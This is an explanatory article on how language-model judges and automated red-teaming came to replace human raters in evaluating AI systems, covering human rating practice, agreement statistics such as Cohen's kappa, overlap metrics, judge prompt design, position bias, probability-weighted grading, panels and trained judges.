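# How language-model judges and automated red-teaming replaced human raters in AI evaluation

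## Human rating before model judges

Evaluating an AI system that produces text requires judging how good its outputs are. Where no program could do this reliably, companies and research groups showed the outputs to human raters they had paid or recruited, and added up the raters' verdicts. Since 2022, much of this work has shifted to model judges, which are language models that evaluators prompt or train to score or compare the outputs of AI systems. A model judge is often closely related to the systems it scores.

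Red-teaming has changed in a similar way. It is the search for inputs that make a system behave badly, so that developers can measure and fix the faults. People used to write these inputs by hand. In automated red-teaming, one model writes them, and a model or classifier scores the replies of the target model (the model under test).

People dispute why models replaced human raters when they did. Running a model may have become cheap enough, or models may have become good enough at judging. Both explanations depend on what human raters did and how well they did it.

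### What human raters did

A rating task usually takes one of two forms. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, the rater scores one answer on a scale (often a five- or seven-point Likert scale) or against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The raters may be crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online with little training, or experts with professional knowledge of the task. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) adds end users, who can judge a dialogue system by talking to it.

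OpenAI's work on InstructGPT is a good example of the full procedure. InstructGPT was a version of the language model GPT-3 that had gone through instruction tuning, further training that makes a model follow plain-language requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. To produce training data, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. For evaluation, they stated which outputs they preferred, scored each output from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it invented facts or gave harmful advice.

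OpenAI had developed much of this routine on summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked labellers to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Labellers in an earlier project had favoured summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor, so this time the researchers trained the labellers and kept checking their judgments. The training set took thousands of labeller hours. Academic studies were less intensive. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, recruited 60 crowd workers for each of two news sources and gave each worker five articles. Three workers chose the best and worst summary of every article, and the researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

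Chatbots were harder to evaluate because raters had to judge a whole conversation. In the ACUTE-Eval method, crowd workers read two complete dialogues and answered a question about the speakers, such as which one sounded more human. *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) found this comparison somewhat more sensitive than separate scores. On one group of systems, it found statistically significant differences between eight pairs, while Likert scores found them between six. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) used the same method for conversational quality and also collected human judgements of safety. People had to hold the conversations before anyone could rate them, which took time. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced BlenderBot, therefore had the chatbot talk to itself during development and kept human conversation partners for the final test, though people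 still judged the conversations.

In machine translation, better systems made the raters' job harder. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, trace how human evaluation changed at WMT, the field's yearly workshop and competition. Crowd workers at first ranked five translations at once, then scored single translations from 0 to 100. WMT later moved to MQM, in which experts mark individual errors, because the 0-to-100 scores often put human translations below machine ones, a mistake the experts did not make. Small differences between good systems also take many judgements to detect. Gehrmann and colleagues cite an estimate of 10,000 perfect judgements for a one-point gap on a 100-point scale, and a survey in which the median human evaluation covered 100 texts.

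Search engines need relevance labels, which record whether a page is useful for a given query. Usually, crowd workers or trained assessors label pages in bulk, and the company checks their labels against a small set of gold labels, ideally from the people who made the searches (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*). Google's guidelines for its raters run to more than 170 pages. More labels do not help if the raters share a misunderstanding. For example, workers who do not realise that a searcher wants to reach a particular website will mark that website down every time.

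Red-teaming needed people to write attacks and to judge whether the replies were bad. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues had crowd workers attack chatbots on a large scale. Judging replies was harder than it sounds. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their contractors whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

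### Measures of agreement

The simplest check on a rater is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It was rarely very high. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group 77.3%. Stiennon and colleagues agreed among themselves on 73% of items when comparing summaries. *HREF* (2024), a later benchmark that still used people, tested 50 applicants on ten easy comparisons and hired 16. Those 16 spent about three minutes on each judgement, and their average agreement was 67%. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) reports that agreement on generated text is usually below what most scales count as acceptable, and that many papers leave it out. A model judge that agrees with people on three items in four may therefore match them about as often as another person would.

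An agreement rate also depends on how often raters would agree by luck. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers and hired labellers agreed on 46% of summary items, which would be worse than guessing between two summaries but is well above guessing among four. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level and negative below it. Suppose two raters each call 90% of a chatbot's replies safe. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of replies. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44. If each verdict were equally common, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. The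 correction for chance matters most in safety work, where bad replies are often rare.

Evaluators usually score a system by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer its answer to an opponent's. They either count a tie as half a win or leave it out. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent. The largest InstructGPT model won 85% of comparisons against plain GPT-3, but 71% against GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt.

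Researchers can measure agreement on single answers (item-level) or on the ranking of whole systems after averaging over many answers (system-level). System-level agreement is generally easier to achieve because random errors on single answers tend to cancel, though consistent errors remain.

### Why word overlap was not enough

Researchers had long had a cheap substitute for human raters. BLEU, which dates from 2002 and was made for translation, and ROUGE, which followed in 2004 and became the usual metric for summaries, both compare an output with a reference text that a person wrote. BLEU looks at runs of one, two, three and four words. For each length $n$ it takes the share $P_n$ of the output's runs that also occur in the reference, then averages the four shares geometrically and multiplies by a penalty $b$ for outputs that are too short:

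$$\text{BLEU} = b \cdot \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log P_n\right)$$

ROUGE is a family of such measures. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Both are based on the assumption that good answers use the same words. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example where this fails. One speaker suggests seeing a film. The reference reply turns the idea down in favour of something active, while the system's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. The system's reply is sensible, but its BLEU score is 0.

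Liu and colleagues compared BLEU scores with human judgment by having 25 volunteers rate chatbot replies from 1 to 5. The volunteers agreed reasonably well (median kappa about 0.55), and scores from two random halves of the group correlated at about 0.95. BLEU scores correlated with the volunteers' ratings at about 0.36 at best on Twitter conversations, and showed no detectable correlation on technical-support conversations.

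In translation, BLEU agrees with human raters somewhat better when its scores are averaged over many segments. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, report that BLEU put 70.8% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as professional raters did. For single segments they use Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs in the same order as the human ranking minus the share in the opposite order. BLEU's tau was between 0.14 and 0.17, which means that, ignoring ties, it agreed with the human order on fewer than 60% of pairs. In dialogue, *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection* (2020) found no correlation between BLEU's ranking and the human ranking even for whole systems, although rankings from two halves of the human raters correlated at 0.87.

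Overlap metrics also became less reliable as models improved. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from their ordinary models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the model they had trained on human preferences. In 2022, Goyal and colleagues found that crowd workers clearly preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of the best specialised systems, even though GPT-3's scored about 7 ROUGE-L points lower. Earlier work had treated a gap of 5 points as large enough to trust.

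One remedy was to train a model on human judgments. Stiennon and colleagues built a reward model that predicts which of two summaries a labeller will prefer. It had not seen news articles in training, but on summaries of them it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The reward model was in a sense already a model judge, but training it took about 65,000 human comparisons on a single task.

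Many researchers kept using ROUGE. Gehrmann and colleagues found that every paper introducing a new summarisation model at the field's main conferences in 2021 reported ROUGE, and 69% reported no other automatic metric.

### How providers charge for a model's verdict

Running a trained model is called inference, and providers charge for it by the token, a word or piece of a word. Prices are usually quoted per million tokens, with one price for the text the model reads and a higher one for the text it writes. The cost of a judgement is then

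$$\text{cost} = \frac{n_{\text{read}} \times p_{\text{read}} + n_{\text{written}} \times p_{\text{written}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

where $n$ is a number of tokens and $p$ a price. A judge has to read its instructions, the question and the answers, and may write only a short verdict. With 1,500 tokens read, 200 written and invented prices of \$1 and \$4 per million, a judgement costs \$0.0023. The evaluator controls much of this. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that putting three worked examples in the judge's prompt made each call four times as expensive. So a fall in the list price is not quite the same thing as a fall in the price of a verdict.

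### Rival explanations of the shift

One possible explanation is that price triggered the switch from human raters to model judges. Evaluators would have wanted to replace human raters all along, and would have done so once a model's verdict cost sufficiently less than a person's. Adoption should then have followed price cuts and begun with the cheapest models. There should also have been a period when evaluators rejected usable model judges as too expensive. The long use of ROUGE gives this account some initial plausibility, because it shows that researchers tolerated a poor measure that cost almost nothing.

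If quality triggered the switch to model judges, adoption should have begun with the best and most expensive model on the market and spread to cheaper ones only once they judged about as well. The precedent is WMT, which moved from crowd workers to more expensive experts when the crowd's scores stopped being reliable.

A third possible explanation is that chatbots created a new need to evaluate open-ended answers. Contractors labeled about 57% of the prompts in InstructGPT's dataset as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% as classification or question answering, which a program can score easily. Zheng and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks with short, checkable answers could not effectively distinguish a chatbot from the base model it was built on, even though users strongly preferred the chatbot. If this explanation is right, the use of model judges should have followed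 the spread of chatbots and been concentrated on open-ended answers, with ordinary programs still scoring exact-answer tests. Human rating need not have declined, since model judges would mostly be doing work that nobody had done before.

These explanations can all be partly true, and some evidence fits all three, such as a good model whose price falls just as chatbots become popular. It is easier to tell them apart when only price or only quality improves, as when a new model judges better than its predecessor but costs more, or when an unchanged model gets cheaper.

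## How a model judge reaches a verdict

A model judge is usually an ordinary chat model with a special prompt. The prompt contains the user's request, the answer or answers to evaluate, instructions on what to look for, and a format for the verdict. The model writes a reply, and a short program extracts the verdict. To switch from judging travel tips to judging essays, an evaluator only has to rewrite the instructions.

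Zheng and colleagues wrote a typical prompt for comparing two answers. They told the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also told it to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, which works only partly. The model writes a short explanation, then a letter for the better answer or for a tie. For two-turn conversations, the researchers first tried a separate prompt for each turn. GPT-4 sometimes misidentified the assistant's earlier answer, so they put both complete conversations into one prompt.

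### Forms of judging and their cost in calls

Zheng and colleagues describe three forms of judging. Pairwise comparison and single-answer grading work as they do for human raters, and single-answer grading uses scores from 1 to 10. Reference-guided grading adds a solution to the prompt so that the judge can check answers against it.

Pairwise comparison needs many more model calls as the number of systems grows, because $n$ systems form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. To reduce the number of calls, evaluators commonly compare every system with one fixed baseline, as Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) note in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*. The table shows how many calls each method needs for $q$ questions if the evaluator makes every comparison in both orders. The examples use 80 questions, the size of Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench.

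| Method | Calls | 6 systems | 20 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer grading | $nq$ | 480 | 1,600 |
| Comparison with an outside baseline | $2nq$ | 960 | 3,200 |
| Comparison of every pair | $n(n-1)q$ | 2,400 | 30,400 |

Single-answer grading costs little to run, but it can miss small differences that a direct comparison of two answers would reveal. Its scores are also likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the evaluator changes the judge model. An 8 from last year's judge may not mean the same as an 8 from this year's, so the evaluator has to grade the old answers again. Comparing each system with a fixed baseline avoids some of these problems, but if the baseline is much weaker than all the systems under test, they will all win nearly every comparison and their win rates will barely differ.

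Reference-guided grading is meant for questions with a right answer, where judges made some surprising mistakes. Zheng and colleagues asked two chatbots for the total price of five books at \$20, three at \$30 and two at \$45. One answered \$115 and the other \$295. GPT-4, judging the answers, declared \$295 correct and wrote out the sum as 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. When they gave GPT-4 the question without the two answers, it reached the right total, \$280.

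"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested three prompts on ten maths questions, with the answers in both orders, giving 20 judgements per prompt. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of them. When the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading, it accepted a wrong answer in 6, often because it copied a mistake from the answers it was grading. Failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate call and its solution was pasted into the judging prompt as a reference. This took one extra call per question. A reference from the judge itself can't help with problems the judge can't solve, so for those the evaluator needs a solution from a person or a stronger model.

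### One comparison in both orders

Judges often favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues give a real example in which GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, answered a request for business etiquette norms in Japan. GPT-3.5 covered bowing, business cards, punctuality, dress, language, gifts and dining. Vicuna-13B left out dress and language but mentioned addressing people by their titles and avoiding direct eye contact.

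The first call put GPT-3.5's answer first. GPT-4 wrote that this answer covered a wider range of topics, citing dress code and language, and chose it. The second call contained the same text but put Vicuna's answer first. This time GPT-4 wrote that Vicuna's answer covered the wider range, citing titles and eye contact, and chose that one.

Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders. Anything else counts as a tie. GPT-4 did not prefer the same answer both times, so GPT-3.5 and Vicuna tied on this question.

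This rule doubles the number of calls, and it records a tie both when the answers are equally good and when the judge is inconsistent. The evaluator can instead make one call per question and choose the order at random. Each verdict is still biased, but over many questions each system comes first about half the time, so the bias roughly cancels. If the judge scores both answers numerically, the evaluator can also average the scores across the two orders. Suppose one answer leads by 2 points when it comes first and trails by 1 when it comes second. Its average lead is half a point, whereas the strict rule would have recorded a tie.

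Showing a judge the two answers in both orders and averaging the results seems to be worth the second call to the model. Salinas and colleagues tried 4,480 judge configurations, combining 80 prompts with seven open-weight models, four levels of randomness, and one order or both. They compared the verdicts with votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous chatbots, and looked at which settings were most common among the 100 best configurations. Averaging over both orders improved agreement with the voters. The format of the verdict mattered almost as much as the choice of model. The best format was a score from 0 to 10 for each answer, ahead of formats such as a single letter for the winner.

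### G-Eval and the probabilities behind a grade

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. When a judge is about to write a grade, it may put 60% on a 3 and 25% on a 4. Ordinary grading keeps only the most likely grade. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) noticed in *G-EVAL* that this loses a lot of information. Many answers tie because one grade (often 3) tends to dominate on a scale from 1 to 5, and because models usually write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals.

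In G-Eval, the evaluator writes a description of the task and one criterion, such as the coherence of a summary. The model expands these into a list of evaluation steps, which becomes part of the prompt. It then reads the article and the summary and fills in a grade on a form. The final score is the sum of each possible grade $s_i$ times the probability $p(s_i)$ that the model gives it:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

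Suppose the judge gives one summary a 2 with probability 0.10, a 3 with 0.60, a 4 with 0.25 and a 5 with 0.05. The summary's score is the average of these ratings weighted by their probabilities, 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.0 + 0.25 = 3.25. If the judge gives another summary a 1 with probability 0.05, a 2 with 0.25, a 3 with 0.60 and a 4 with 0.10, that summary scores 2.75. Both summaries would have received a 3 if the judge had reported only its most likely rating.

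The model may also put some probability on tokens that are not grades, which would make the sum too low. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore divides the sum by the total probability of the allowed grades. Providers don't always reveal these probabilities. OpenAI did not for GPT-4 at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each summary 20 times and used the share of each grade to estimate its probability.

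In tests by Liu, Iter and colleagues, the weighting helped, but only a little with GPT-4, the better model. They compared the judge's ordering of summaries with the human one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical. The weighting raised the correlation from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. On Kendall's tau, GPT-4 scored higher without the weighting, which the researchers attributed to the way the measure handles ties.

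Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) reported a broader test in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They ran four judges on pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one, and compared the probability-weighted average grade with the single most likely grade. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o graded one answer at a time without an explanation, averaging raised its accuracy on the RewardBench test set from 84.0% to 88.0%. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%. Averaging requires no extra calls to the model, as long as the provider reveals the probabilities.

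Most of the weighted average's benefit seems to come from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely grades tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the weighted average favoured the right answer 72% of the time. Giving GPT-4o 99 grades to choose from instead of 9 didn't reduce ties, as its most likely grades then tied on 20% of pairs. Researchers still use the weighted average with fine scales. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, has GPT-4o grade replies from 0 to 100 for how well they accord with human values. If GPT-4o gives a 60% probability to a grade of 30 and 40% to a grade of 40, the reply scores 34.

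### Grading one criterion at a time

In the Japan example, GPT-4 picked whichever topics favoured the answer placed first. A rubric leaves less room for this because the evaluator decides beforehand what counts. The judge then checks each criterion separately, and a program adds up the points.

A rubric for the same request might give 3 points for advising people to exchange business cards with both hands, 2 for punctuality and 2 for using people's titles. GPT-3.5's answer would earn 5 of the 7 points, for cards and punctuality, and Vicuna's would earn 4, for punctuality and titles. The order of the answers doesn't matter, because the judge sees only one at a time. But the evaluator who writes the rubric partly decides the result by choosing the weights. If titles were worth 3 points and cards 2, Vicuna would win by 5 to 4.

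Some rubrics are general enough to fit any request. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o adds a point if the answer is relevant, another if it deals with a substantial part of the question, a third if it answers the basic elements in a useful way, and so on up to five points. The judge can check all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call. Separate calls prevent the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next, but the model must reread the request and the answer each time.

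Breaking a judgement into general qualities does not necessarily improve it. Salinas and colleagues tried averaging scores for conciseness, clarity, adherence, comprehensiveness and style, and this did worse than giving each answer an overall score.

Criteria written for a particular kind of task look more promising. Lail and Markham (2026), who work at the evaluation company Composo AI, tested them in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. They used RewardBench 2, where each request comes with one good answer and three worse ones. The judge scores all four separately and is correct only if the good answer scores higher than the other three. The benchmark's standard prompt is nearly the same as Zheng and colleagues' prompt for single answers. Lail and Markham added one sentence to it for each type of task. For maths, they told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct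 steps and an accurate final answer.

The extra sentence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% at almost no cost. On maths, GPT-5.4 rose from 61% to 73%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75% to 68%. There were only 183 maths questions, so the drop may be noise, but it is a reason to test a criterion on the judge that will use it before relying on it.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Many prompts ask a judge to explain its reasoning before giving a grade, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that when they took the weighted average of judges' scores, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 cases. Salinas and colleagues found that judges agreed less with human voters when asked for an explanation or for their own answer to the request.

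Wang and colleagues attribute this to the judge settling on a grade too early. Its probabilities cover several grades before it writes anything, but once it has written a paragraph about the answer's faults, a low grade is almost the only one that fits. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's grades on RewardBench, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.103 to 0.039 when it had to give an explanation first. The weighted average then adds little, because nearly all the probability is on one grade.

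However, small models often depended heavily on the explanation when they had to name the better of two answers. Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained specifically for judging, was right 75.4% of the time on MT-Bench with an explanation and 33.4% without one. When it scored answers one at a time, it reached 81.6% without an explanation. Explaining also helped GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' maths test, perhaps because the prompt required it to work out a solution rather than comment briefly on the answers.

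All these tests used models that write a few sentences of reasoning when asked, but many newer models can reason at length before they reply. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared judges in reasoning and non-reasoning modes, measuring their accuracy and token use. The trade-off between accuracy and cost varied across benchmarks. When both modes give the same verdict, the extra tokens are wasted, so in principle an evaluator could save money by turning reasoning on only when it improves the verdict. The possible gain from choosing the better mode case by case was smaller for larger models, which already judged more accurately without reasoning.

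### Repeated calls and panels

Judges' scores are somewhat random, so the same prompt can produce a 6 on one call and an 8 on the next. A simple remedy is to ask several times and average the scores. Lail and Markham averaged eight scores per answer, with the models' reasoning modes switched off. In the table, a cost of 1.0 is the cost of one GPT-5.4 score per answer.

| Judge | Method | Accuracy | Relative cost |
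|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | One score | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | One score, added criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mean of eight | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mean of eight, added criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Mean of eight, added criterion | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mean of eight, added criterion | 85.8% | 1.3 |

Eight samples cost only about five times as much as one because the provider charges only once for reading the prompt. Three samples gave roughly 70% of the gain. The small models benefited most, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model, had the highest accuracy. An evaluator with a limited budget may therefore do better to run a small judge several times than a large one once.

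Some of this improvement probably comes from how the benchmark treats ties. RewardBench 2 counts a tie for first place as an error, and with eight samples GPT-5.4's ties fell from 20.4% of requests to 4.5%, a 16-point drop that is larger than the 10-point gain in accuracy. Breaking ties correctly is useful, but an evaluator who already uses G-Eval's weighting may gain less from repeated calls. Lail and Markham point out that reasoning might also reduce the randomness, in which case repeated calls would help a reasoning judge less.

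Two more elaborate methods were not worth their cost. Showing the judge a scored example helped by a point or two with one sample, but made no real difference with eight. Using a small model first, and a large one only when the small model's scores varied a lot, did no better than simpler methods that cost about the same.

Averaging several calls to one model does not correct mistakes that the model makes every time. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstatter and colleagues (2024) proposed using a panel of different models. The paper argues that a single large judge is costly and biased towards its own outputs, and that very large models are often unnecessary for judging. According to *LLM Juries for Evaluation*, a blog post by the software vendor Comet, the panel judged better than one large model at less than a seventh of the cost.

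How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If three judges were each right 80% of the time and made errors independently, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. If they all failed on the same questions, the vote would be right only 80% of the time. Models from different companies probably share fewer errors than copies of one model, but their errors are unlikely to be fully independent because the models have learned from much of the same text. In some panels the models also discuss the case before they decide, which could correct errors or spread them.

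### Judges trained for the task

Evaluators can also train a model specifically to judge. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Prometheus* because they considered GPT-4 unreliable as a judge for other researchers. It was expensive and closed, and users had no control over version changes. A judge with open weights stays the same for as long as the evaluator keeps the file, so model updates don't cause its scores to drift.

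*Prometheus* describes a judge trained on 1,000 rubrics, 20,000 instructions and 100,000 pieces of written feedback. It claims that the judge matches GPT-4, provided it receives a rubric and a reference answer. Because GPT-4 wrote the feedback, the judge mainly learned to imitate GPT-4's judgements. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, calls this kind of transfer to a cheaper model "distillation" and distinguishes it from fine-tuning that adapts a judge to a particular field. Both kinds of training add an initial expense, but each verdict afterwards costs little if the judge is small.

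The main weakness of trained judges is that they may do badly on requests unlike those in their training data. Salinas and colleagues tested two of them, PandaLM-7B and JudgeLM-7B, on Chatbot Arena conversations, which were longer and more complex than the judges' training examples. PandaLM-7B matched the human verdict 38% of the time and JudgeLM-7B 42%. Guessing at random among a win, a loss and a tie would give 33%, and always choosing the longer answer also gave 42%. An open model with fewer than 10 billion parameters that was not trained as a judge reached 45% with a well-chosen prompt, and a larger one reached 49%.

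That small untrained judge matched the 70-billion-parameter version of PandaLM even on PandaLM's own test set, where both scored 67%. Wang and colleagues got similar results. With single-answer grading and no explanation, the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.3% on RewardBench, while Prometheus-2-7B scored 75.2%. Special training can still make sense for an evaluator who needs a fixed judge for one narrow task, but a newer general model with a good prompt is a strong alternative.

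### Judges that use tools

A judge can't check a fact that neither its prompt nor its training supplied. One solution is to search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* counts such a search as a judging technique only if the judge itself receives the documents. Giving documents to the model that writes the answers may improve the answers, but it doesn't help the judge check them.

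The problem is greater when the target model is an agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent asked to fix a bug may report in its final message that the program now works, but a judge that reads only this message cannot tell whether it does. A judge with access to the same files can open the changed code, run the program, read the error log and then decide what to check next. Each step adds text for the judge to read, so the cost of a verdict depends on how much the judge inspects. If a fixed test can settle the matter, an ordinary program can run it for less. The judge is more useful for things such a test would miss, such as whether the agent also deleted a file it should have left alone.

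## How often model judges agree with people

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more often than the raters agreed with one another. This was true on both first questions and follow-ups only when they left out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. With those included, GPT-4 was slightly ahead on first questions and slightly behind on follow-ups. Later studies have found agreement ranging from human-level to too weak for the judge to be of much use. Much of the difference comes from the task, the prompt and how researchers calculate agreement.

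### GPT-4 and 58 raters on MT-Bench

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, maths, coding and the humanities. Every question has a follow-up. For example, a model is asked to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B.

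The 58 raters were mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues counted as experts. They read much the same instructions as GPT-4 and compared answers from two unnamed models. Each rater judged at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers in both orders. The researchers calculated how often GPT-4 and a randomly chosen rater gave the same verdict on a randomly chosen question, and how often two different raters did.

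| Verdicts counted | Turn | GPT-4 and a rater | Two raters | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wins only | First | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Clear wins only | Second | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| All verdicts | First | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| All verdicts | Second | 66% | 67% | 33% |

The "all verdicts" rows include ties, and a GPT-4 verdict counts as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places. The "clear wins" rows exclude all ties, which removed 484 of the 1,343 first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and a rater, or 36%. The excluded comparisons were probably the harder ones, so the 85% describes how often GPT-4 agreed with raters on the easier two-thirds. This may not matter to an evaluator who only wants a win rate over many questions, because a tie usually counts as half a win for each side. The 66% is more relevant to someone who needs to know which of two particular answers is better.

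GPT-4 and the raters also agreed more often when one model was much better than the other. They agreed on about 70% of clear wins when the two models had similar win rates, and on nearly all of them when the win rates were far apart. Several MT-Bench pairs were lopsided because they included LLaMA-13B, a base model that hadn't been trained to follow requests and often wrote repetitive or irrelevant answers. The 85% average would have been lower if all six models had been similar in quality. The 70% figure is a more realistic guide for developers, who often want to compare two versions of the same system.

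The results were similar outside the laboratory. In a sample of 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors asked their own questions, GPT-4 agreed with the voter on 87% of clear wins and 64% of all verdicts. Each conversation had only one voter, so agreement between people could not be measured for comparison.

When raters on MT-Bench disagreed with GPT-4, they were shown its explanation. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 was right, because people may find a fluent explanation reasonable whichever answer it favours. A stricter test would also have shown them an equally fluent argument for the other side.

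### Agreement beyond chance

An agreement rate of 85% can describe a good judge or a nearly useless one. Suppose a judge and a person each prefer the newer of two chatbots 60% of the time. By chance alone they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of comparisons. If they actually agree on 85%, Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.69$$

If a judge and a person instead each call 90% of a chatbot's replies safe, chance agreement is 82%, and the same 85% agreement gives

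$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.17$$

In this second case, a program that labelled every reply safe without reading it would agree with the person 90% of the time. Its raw agreement would be higher than the judge's, but its kappa would be 0.

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, found a milder version of this problem in practice. They deliberately chose an easy task so that any disagreement could be attributed to the judge. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and thirteen judges decided whether each answer was correct, given a list of accepted answers. Eleven of the judges were language models, and two were simple programs that searched the text for an accepted answer. On average, each human rater agreed with the raters' majority verdict 98.5% of the time.

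Nearly all the judges had high raw agreement with people. To correct for chance, Thakur and colleagues used Scott's pi, a statistic closely related to kappa that estimates chance agreement from both raters' pooled labels. With 100 as perfect agreement, the human raters scored 96, while Llama-3 70B, Llama-3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo scored in the high 80s. Llama-3 8B agreed with people well over 80% of the time, but its pi was only 59.

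These gaps affected the final scores. Some judges with more than 90% raw agreement gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human score, and even the best judges were off by up to 5 points. Many judges also sometimes rejected an answer identical to one on the list. If a judge can make that mistake on trivia, its raw agreement on harder tasks may also overstate its reliability.

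### A judge more consistent than people

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator in which language models take the place of the people whose preferences help to train a chatbot. They gave 34 crowd workers a 25-question test and recruited the 16 who passed. These workers chose the better of two answers to a request and could not declare a tie.

The researchers compared each kind of annotator's verdicts with the majority vote of three workers. A fourth worker agreed with the majority 66% of the time. A pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from several models and prompts, agreed 65% of the time, and the best single GPT-4 prompt agreed 68% of the time. By this measure the models did as well as people, though agreement was low for both. With two options and evenly divided verdicts, 65% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.3. On MT-Bench, where raters had three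 options, 66% would correspond to about 0.5 if all three were equally common.

GPT-4 was much more consistent than the workers, but here that consistency led to a wrong conclusion. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one verdict differed from the majority of three other verdicts by the same kind of annotator. The rate was 0.35 for people and 0.1 for a single GPT-4 prompt.

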